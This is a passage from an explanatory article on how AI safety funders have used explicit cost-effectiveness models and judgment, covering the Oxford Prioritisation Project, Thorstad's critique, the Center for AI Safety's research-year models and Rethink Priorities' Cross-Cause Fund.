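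The effect is easy to see in an invented calculation, which does not use the project's own figures for cost or risk. Suppose that one more AI safety researcher costs $1.8 million over a career and lowers the risk of extinction by one in a million. The benefit per dollar is then the number of future person-years, multiplied by 0.000001 and divided by 1.8 million:

| Person-years in the future | What this could mean | Person-years gained per dollar |
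|---|---|---|
| 10¹¹ | 10 billion people for 10 years | 0.056 |
| 10¹³ | 10 billion people for 1,000 years | 5.6 |
| 10¹⁷ | 10 billion people for 10 million years | 56,000 |
| 10⁴⁷ | A 0.1% chance of 10⁵⁰ person-years | 5.6 × 10³⁴ |

The figure in the first row is implausibly low for a civilisation that survives, because ten billion people would live that many person-years in a decade. The last row comes from another reader, who suggested that any such model should allow at least a 0.1% chance of more than 10⁵⁰ years of human life. The reader based this on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimates of how many people could live if humanity settled other galaxies. The team's upper limit was about ten orders of magnitude below Bostrom's most conservative estimates.

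Someone suggested that settling other galaxies might have a very low probability. The reader replied that one in a million would not be low enough, and the arithmetic supports this. A one-in-a-million chance of 10⁵⁰ person-years still adds 10⁴⁴ person-years to the average, 10²⁷ times the team's figure. To keep the average near 10¹⁷, the team would have needed to put the chance of such a future at about 1 in 10³³, or to give a reason for leaving it out. By comparison, replacing MIRI's 18% chance of success with one in a million lowers the result by a factor of only about 180,000.

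The ranking also depends on how much the researcher reduces the risk, so an argument about the number of future people alone is incomplete. A hypothetical bed-net charity that saves 50 years of life for $5,000 gains 0.01 person-years per dollar, which is less than any row in the table. If the researcher lowers the risk by only one in a billion, each figure in the table falls by a factor of 1,000. The bed nets then do better than the first two rows and worse than the others.

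A prior would soften the effect as well. Cutting the future from 10¹⁷ to 10¹¹ lowers the raw estimate by a factor of a million, but with Dickens's basic prior and an estimate whose spread is 1.5 orders of magnitude, the final score falls only to about a quarter of its earlier value. That could still change the order. If four scores were evenly spaced over a factor of 100, neighbours would differ by a factor of about 4.6, so MIRI would stay only slightly ahead of the next charity. The prior makes the ranking steadier, but it does so by giving little weight to the whole MIRI model, including the parts that the team had good reason to believe.

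The reader who raised the objection also doubted that such questions would become answerable with time. In ten years, the reader argued, people might know whether MIRI had published useful work, but not whether funding it had displaced better research, or how good the far future would be. The reader was undecided about whether numerical models were better than careful qualitative analysis, but welcomed the project because so few people used serious models to make decisions.

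### Costs and the leaders' review

In their October 2017 review, Sittler and Lagerros estimated how much time they had spent on the project. Sittler had recorded about 150 hours of focused work but thought the real total was closer to 500, plus at least 200 hours of less focused time. Lagerros estimated 100 hours. By these estimates, the two leaders spent about 800 hours, not counting the rest of the team's time.

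One reader objected that 800 hours was a crazy amount of work for a £10,000 grant. The reader argued that the two could have taken minimum-wage jobs and given their earnings, along with the original £10,000, to almost any reasonably effective charity. The reader first thought they would have earned more than £10,000, but 800 hours at £7.50 an hour comes to £6,000.

A team member agreed that the grant was too small for the effort, and added that 800 hours was an underestimate. But the member disagreed that almost any charity would do, because the team's estimates differed by a factor of 100. Adding the £6,000 in wages to the gift would increase it by 60%, so on those estimates choosing the best of the four charities over the worst is worth far more.

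This defence depends on where the money would otherwise have gone. The Centre for Effective Altruism probably wouldn't have spent it on something a hundred times worse, and the leaders guessed that other uses of the money might have been about as good. If so, the models had to improve the choice by more than 60% to match the value of the lost wages. Nobody can tell whether they did, because the only evidence that 80,000 Hours was the better choice comes from the same models.

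The leaders wanted to publish useful research, train future researchers and donors, and liven up the local effective altruism group, and had never meant the grant to be the main benefit. They published 38 blog posts but considered only the quantitative models a substantial contribution, and they called even those extremely speculative. No more than ten people came to hear the final decision. Sittler gave one particular member a 15% chance of becoming a prioritisation researcher and, if that happened, a 30% chance that the project would be the cause, for a combined chance of under 5%.

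Sittler suspected, with low confidence, that the project had done slightly more harm than good. He thought that without it he would have been happier and less stressed, had more time for his studies and probably published some thoughts on charities anyway. He would probably have refused to do it again. He still thought the project could prove worthwhile if what he had learned improved a major career decision, or if another group tried the idea with much better results. The two leaders guessed that between a quarter and three-quarters of the project's value came from what they themselves had learned.

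They were more positive about the modelling. Everyone, including the less experienced members, made much more progress once they started modelling specific charities. People who disagreed could say which input they would change, and a fixed end to each meeting kept the discussion focused. Lagerros thought the six-hour session on the final inputs might have been as productive as the first few weeks of the project combined. This is weak evidence that modelling itself helped, because by then the team was also smaller, had a narrower task and faced a deadline.

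Sittler and Lagerros advised any group repeating the experiment to build numerical models, however simple, from the first day. They recommended a small team of experienced people, a shortlist fixed in advance, and either a month of meetings or a week of full-time work. They also thought £1,000 to £2,000 might have brought nearly all the benefits of £10,000, though several people they respected disagreed.

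## Explicit models and judgment in AI safety funding, 2018 to 2026

The largest funders of AI safety continued to rely mainly on judgment after 2017. Nick Beckstead, who had led Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of MIRI, later ran the Future Fund, which the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX financed until the exchange collapsed in 2022. He reported that the fund made rough expected-value calculations for only a minority of its grants. For many applications, he also had some standard numbers in mind, such as the probability of each existential risk and how much more work could lower it. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, divided its money among several worldviews, or sets of moral and factual beliefs, instead of giving it all to whatever had the highest expected value.

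### The case for judgment

In a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant defended this practice by describing how they had once chosen where to work. They had considered how freely they could choose their research, whether they could speak publicly and how easily they could change course later. To model that decision, they would have had to value their research at each organisation in the same unit as donations and estimate the benefit of persuading future decision-makers. They would also have needed probabilities for events such as the organisation closing or a rival laboratory revealing that it was two years from human-level AI.

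The participant thought that even a finished model would take most of its inputs from gut feeling. They offered to bet at 100 to 1 that their opponent could not build a model in 1,000 hours that captured most of the relevant considerations and drew its inputs from evidence. The participant would have judged the result, so the odds mainly reflect their confidence.

The participant used the workplace example and the bet in answering the opponent, who had pointed out that medicine is harder to test than physics, but that doctors still shouldn't trust clinical intuition over a randomised trial. The participant objected that nobody can run a randomised trial on an arms race or the collapse of civilisation. This is true, but intuition has no better evidence to draw on in those cases. The participant's argument works well against a model meant to replace judgment entirely, but it is much weaker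 against a model of one part of a decision, which a funder can use to check whether their beliefs are consistent.

Another essay on the forum compared the problem to poker. Calculating the odds of an opponent's hand helps a player who knows the deck, but someone who has never heard of card games should first learn the rules. Similarly, a funder who doesn't know which events could cause or prevent an AI catastrophe may learn more from mapping the possibilities than from assigning probabilities to the few they have thought of.

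Readers of *Refusing to quantify is refusing to think about trade-offs* argued over whether the realistic alternative to calculation is "vibes-based analysis". One objected that moral philosophers had reasoned about how to act long before anyone calculated the cost-effectiveness of charities. Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of MIRI supports this objection, since Open Philanthropy's staff and advisers spent many hours considering reasons that they never combined into a number.

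### Thorstad's corrections to the value of the future

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), David Thorstad, a philosopher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, argued that common estimates of the value of reducing existential risk are too high, often by many orders of magnitude. He accepted for the sake of argument that donors should maximise total welfare and that future people count fully, but objected that the calculations treat the risk over all of history as if it were one risk, ignore other dangers and assume a large population.

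Thorstad illustrated the first mistake with a calculation by Nick Bostrom, who found that if Earth could support 10¹⁶ future lives, cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 million lives. The multiplication is correct, but the risk being cut is the total over a billion years. A cut of that size requires humanity to have at least a one-in-100-million chance of surviving that long, which means an average risk of no more than about two in a million per century. Many people who make such calculations put the risk this century at 15% to 20%, so a reduction that sounds tiny may require making every century about 100,000 times safer.

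The second mistake is to ignore background risk, meaning all the dangers that a project does not address. Thorstad reworked a published estimate for a $250 billion biosecurity programme that would cut the risk of biological extinction by 1%. The estimate assumed that ten billion people would live for another million years, which gives 10¹⁶ years of life. If the total risk of extinction is 20% per century, the expected future is much shorter:

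10¹² × (0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + …) = 4 × 10¹² years of life

That is only four centuries' worth. At the original study's highest figure for biological risk, 2% per century, the programme costs 12.5 cents per year of life saved, or $50 once the background risk is included. If the programme lowers the risk only in the present century, which Thorstad thought more realistic, it costs $250. His benchmark for the best global health charities was about $100.

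If the world is very dangerous, the case for reducing any one danger is therefore weaker, because something else will probably destroy humanity soon afterwards. If total risk is 1% per century and half of that is biological, a programme that helps only in the present century costs about $50 per year of life and does better than the health charities.

The third mistake, which many estimates make, is to assume that humanity will fill whatever space it has. Birth rates are falling almost everywhere. Thorstad cited a projection by the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born. The philosopher William MacAskill had given an illustrative future with 50 million billion people. Groups with high birth rates might eventually reverse the decline, though Thorstad doubted that their distant descendants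 would keep having large families.

He also tested a model in which humanity spreads through space at a tenth of the speed of light. In that model, a project to prevent extinction did more good than spending the same money on global health if the risk of extinction was below about 1.3% per century. When Thorstad then supposed that settlers would spend a thousand years developing each new planet before moving on, the risk had to be about ten times lower for the project to do more good.

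These corrections would have greatly reduced the Oxford Prioritisation Project's MIRI estimate, which assumed 10¹⁷ future person-years. With ten billion people and a 20% risk per century, that number falls by a factor of about 25,000. The hypothetical researcher, who cost $1.8 million, would then add two or three person-years per dollar instead of 56,000. That is still far more than the 0.01 for bed nets, so the comparison depends on whether a researcher really has that much effect.

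The value of surviving this century also depends on whether the danger is temporary. If humanity has to survive the arrival of advanced AI only once, and risk then falls permanently to almost nothing, doing so secures an enormous future. Thorstad mostly set this "time of perils" hypothesis aside in the paper. His argument gives no reason to prefer judgment to calculation, and he could find the omissions only because other people had published their calculations.

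### Counting years of research

A model can leave out the far future by measuring a grant's more immediate effects. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that does safety research and tries to draw more researchers into the field, commissioned such models of its own programmes and similar ones. It described its method and results in *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) and two companion posts.

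The model's unit, the quality-adjusted research year, is a year of full-time work on adversarial robustness (making AI systems resistant to inputs designed to fool them), done now by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity. The model weights a professor's time at ten times a scientist's, and an engineer's or doctoral student's time at a tenth of a scientist's. It also multiplies each year by the relevance of the topic, the researcher's productivity and the chance that they are still working in AI. The benefit of a programme is the number of units with it minus the number without it.

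In one simple example, a $100,000 programme reaches 100 researchers who will each work for 60 years. Each has a 1% chance of moving from irrelevant work to adversarial robustness. The programme gains 100 × 60 × 0.01 = 60 research years, or 600 per $1 million.

The Center for AI Safety published these figures for real programmes, and the professional study added two hypothetical grants as baselines:

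| Programme | Cost | Research years gained | Research years per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social event at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Workshop at NeurIPS | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge, a research competition | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Undergraduate stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Funding a talented scientist for one year (hypothetical) | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
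| Student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Funding a talented doctoral student for five years (hypothetical) | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| MLSS, a student programme | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Atlas, a student programme | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |

The social event did so well mainly because it cost about $15 per participant. The model assumed that attending made people's later research very slightly more relevant to safety, which adds up over many careers. The event would not be as cost-effective on a larger budget, so the Center for AI Safety did not conclude that it should stop running workshops and competitions.

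The assumed changes were small. For the competition, the assumption was that 2% of the scientists' and students' research would move to the competition's topic, raising the average relevance of their research from 5.05 to 5.15 times that of adversarial robustness. The model's inputs for such shifts were based on practitioners' stated beliefs, and the Center for AI Safety admitted that this was not a robust way to estimate something so important. It recommended comparing participants' publications with those of similar researchers who had not taken part.

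The weight for relevance causes much the same problem here as the value of the far future did in the Oxford model. Two plausible views of which topics matter could change a programme's result by a factor of more than 1,000. Timing also matters when a funder compares students with professionals. The model counts research as 20% less valuable for each year it is delayed, so one research year now is worth about six in eight years' time. For someone who thinks research becomes 20% more valuable each year, one research year now is worth only 0.23 in eight years' time.

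The unit also excludes everyone who does not do research, so a lobbyist, politician or military leader who makes AI safer adds nothing to the total. A funder can use these models to choose between a workshop and a competition on the same topic, but not between research and policy.

### Six people estimate nine grants

Dickens, the Oxford team and the Center for AI Safety each produced one set of estimates, so they give little indication of how much informed people would disagree. In 2022 an organiser asked six researchers with some knowledge of AI safety to value the same nine grants that Open Philanthropy made in 2018. One of them was Daniel Filan, whose offhand guess Dickens had used in his 2016 model.

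The participants estimated how much value each grant had added beyond what would have happened without it, relative to the other grants. They first used two methods. In the first, an app showed them pairs of grants and they entered how many times better one was than the other. In the second, they compared each grant with a leading grant of its type, then compared the leading grants with a year of work by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. After seeing both results, they gave a best guess, discussed the grants for an hour and then estimated again.

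In the first results, the same person's two estimates for the same grant often did not overlap, even though each was a range meant to have a 90% chance of containing the answer. For example, someone might in effect have valued a grant at 10 to 100 by one method and at 500 to 1,000 by the other. One participant called the results "clearly mediocre" and thought some of the others' ranges were much too narrow.

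After the discussion, the participants mostly agreed. For a grant to study the global politics of AI at Oxford, the widest final range ran from 0.1 to 1,000 and the narrowest from 48 to 90. All six ranges overlap, but only between 48 and 54, and one goes down to −16, which allows for the possibility that the grant did harm. The agreement may also partly reflect social pressure, or the fact that everyone had read the organiser's own summaries of the grants. Several people gave most of the total value to a single grant, and one gave 71% to the Oxford grant.

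The organiser also estimated the Oxford group's effect directly. The inputs were a 12% chance of human-level AI before 2030, a 30% chance that it would then be built in Britain, a 90% chance that DeepMind would build it, and a rise from 50% to 55% in the chance of a good outcome. The published answer was a cut in existential risk of 0.081 percentage points, half of what the inputs give (0.12 × 0.30 × 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.00162, or 0.162 percentage points). A reader objected that the calculation left out the group's main purpose, bringing more people into the field. Both problems are easy to find because the calculation has so few steps, whereas a participant's bare judgment that one grant was three times as good as another could not be checked in this way.

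### The Cross-Cause Fund

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares charitable causes, went further than any of these projects in May 2026 by using a model to divide real donations. Its Cross-Cause Fund covers global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks, which include AI. Putting such causes on one scale had proved hard in an earlier Rethink Priorities model. That model drew 150,000 random samples by default, but one user noted that the advantage of work to prevent extinction appeared only with billions. Almost all of that advantage came from outcomes so rare that an ordinary run would miss them.

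At its launch, the new model worked in five steps:

1. It estimated the effects of eight funds in their own units. For AI, biosecurity and nuclear funds, the unit was the expected number of years of life saved by preventing catastrophes.
2. It sorted each fund's effects into a grid of six time periods, from the next five years to more than 500 years away, and eight attitudes to risk. One attitude takes the plain expected value, while others discount optimistic scenarios or give extra weight to avoiding harm.
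3. It scored every fund under 14 worldviews. Each worldview has its own attitude to risk, its own weights for people and animals, and a weight from 0 to 1 for each time period.
4. It reduced the scores of funds that do not work on AI, to allow for the chance that AI makes their work pointless.
5. It combined the worldviews by nine different methods and averaged the resulting allocations. Each fund's score fell as it received more money, so the next dollar could go elsewhere.

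The weight given to the last time period can decide the outcome under a single worldview. Suppose that one fund saves 1,000 years of life soon and none later, while another saves 10 soon and a billion after 500 years. The first fund wins by 100 to 1 if the last period has a weight of zero, but the second wins by about 100 to 1 if that weight is one in 10,000.

When a user asked about this, Rethink Priorities confirmed that any weight meaningfully above zero makes the scores of catastrophic-risk funds very large. The 14 worldviews limit the effect. Five of them, with 30% of the total credence, give no weight to anything more than 100 years away. Some cautious worldviews also avoid projects that might accidentally increase existential risk. The allocation is therefore steadier than any one worldview's ranking, but this is because the staff decided how much credence to give each worldview.

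The model also largely assumes the time of perils hypothesis, which Thorstad treated as the main way to avoid his argument's conclusion. Rethink Priorities acknowledged this as a weakness, since risk might instead stay constant or rise and fall repeatedly. It chose the hypothesis partly because people who work on catastrophic risks commonly believe it, and partly because it made the calculation manageable.

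At launch, about 46% of the money went to animal welfare and the rest to global health and catastrophic risks. One user thought this was too much for animals when AI might soon transform the world. The model cut the scores of work outside AI by 40%, a figure a staff member chose after informally asking several people, some of them at AI laboratories. Raising the cut to 90% would make AI safety six times as attractive relative to everything else, but the AI fund would gain little. This is because the fund would still get no money under worldviews averse to long shots, and under worldviews that favour them, the money is split among several funds.

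In one Rethink Priorities example, a donor with $100 million to give cares only about people, counts the far future and accepts risk. The model puts $60 million into biosecurity, $40 million into nuclear safety and nothing into the AI fund. Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund* website warns that the split among the catastrophic-risk funds is less certain than the rest because it depends on how much of the total risk comes from AI, pathogens and nuclear weapons. Many AI safety donors would reject the assumptions behind that split.

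Another user objected that the researchers had mostly worked on animals and catastrophic risks, and that people with different backgrounds might have made hundreds of small decisions differently. Rethink Priorities replied that it knew of no unbiased organisation in effective altruism, itself included, and that it dealt with this by publishing its assumptions. It asked critics to name the inputs they thought were wrong. That is a fair request of an expert, but most donors cannot check hundreds of choices and must still decide whether to trust the people who made them.

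A third user asked why the model ignored ants and termites in the soil, whose numbers change when farms use more or less land. A researcher answered that modelling is most useful when people know enough to build a solid framework and justify the main inputs. Advocates of judgment make the same point about AI safety. The user replied that effects more than 500 years away are also very uncertain. The researcher responded that scholars have at least developed frameworks for extinction risk and broadly agree that preventing extinction is good. But people who share that view disagree about whether AI safety work has so far made extinction less likely.

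The fund has since distributed more than $700,000. A user commenting below Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund our first distribution round* asked how the model produced its estimate that one animal charity helped 3.6 to 22 hens per dollar. While explaining the calculation, the researcher noticed a typing error and corrected the upper figure to 29. The user then pointed out that the model reduced the figure from one of its two sources by 70%, because additional money does less good than earlier money, but did not reduce the figure from the other.

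Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* describes further changes. Donors can now set a separate AI adjustment for each fund and raise a score if they expect AI to make a fund's work more effective. The model also treats the possibility that effects fade over time separately from the possibility that nobody can tell whether the effects are good or bad. It uses six methods of combining worldviews instead of nine.

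### MIRI and 80,000 Hours after 2017

The Oxford team based its estimate for MIRI on an 18% chance that MIRI would solve its research agenda. In 2020 MIRI announced that the main line of research it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. In 2024 it put policy and public communication ahead of research, and in 2025 its leaders Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published a book arguing that nobody should build superhuman AI. 80,000 Hours, which had won the Oxford grant, announced in 2025 that it would concentrate on helping people make the arrival of human-level AI go well.

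The Oxford model gave MIRI's research an 82% chance of failing. A model built in 2017 could also have given some value to what would remain after a failure, such as experienced staff and a public reputation, but it could hardly have predicted that MIRI would use them to campaign for a halt to AI development. 80,000 Hours had presumably spent the £10,000 long before it changed direction, so the change is little evidence of whether the grant was a good one. It does undercut the 2017 argument that 80,000 Hours would stay ahead of MIRI partly because some of the people it advised would go into global health.

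Dickens changed his mind as well. In 2024 he prioritized existential risk over animal welfare and chose PauseAI US, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development. He said he had previously considered existential risk too little for emotional reasons. He also doubted that researchers would make advanced AI safe before it arrived, and thought campaigning for regulation was more promising.
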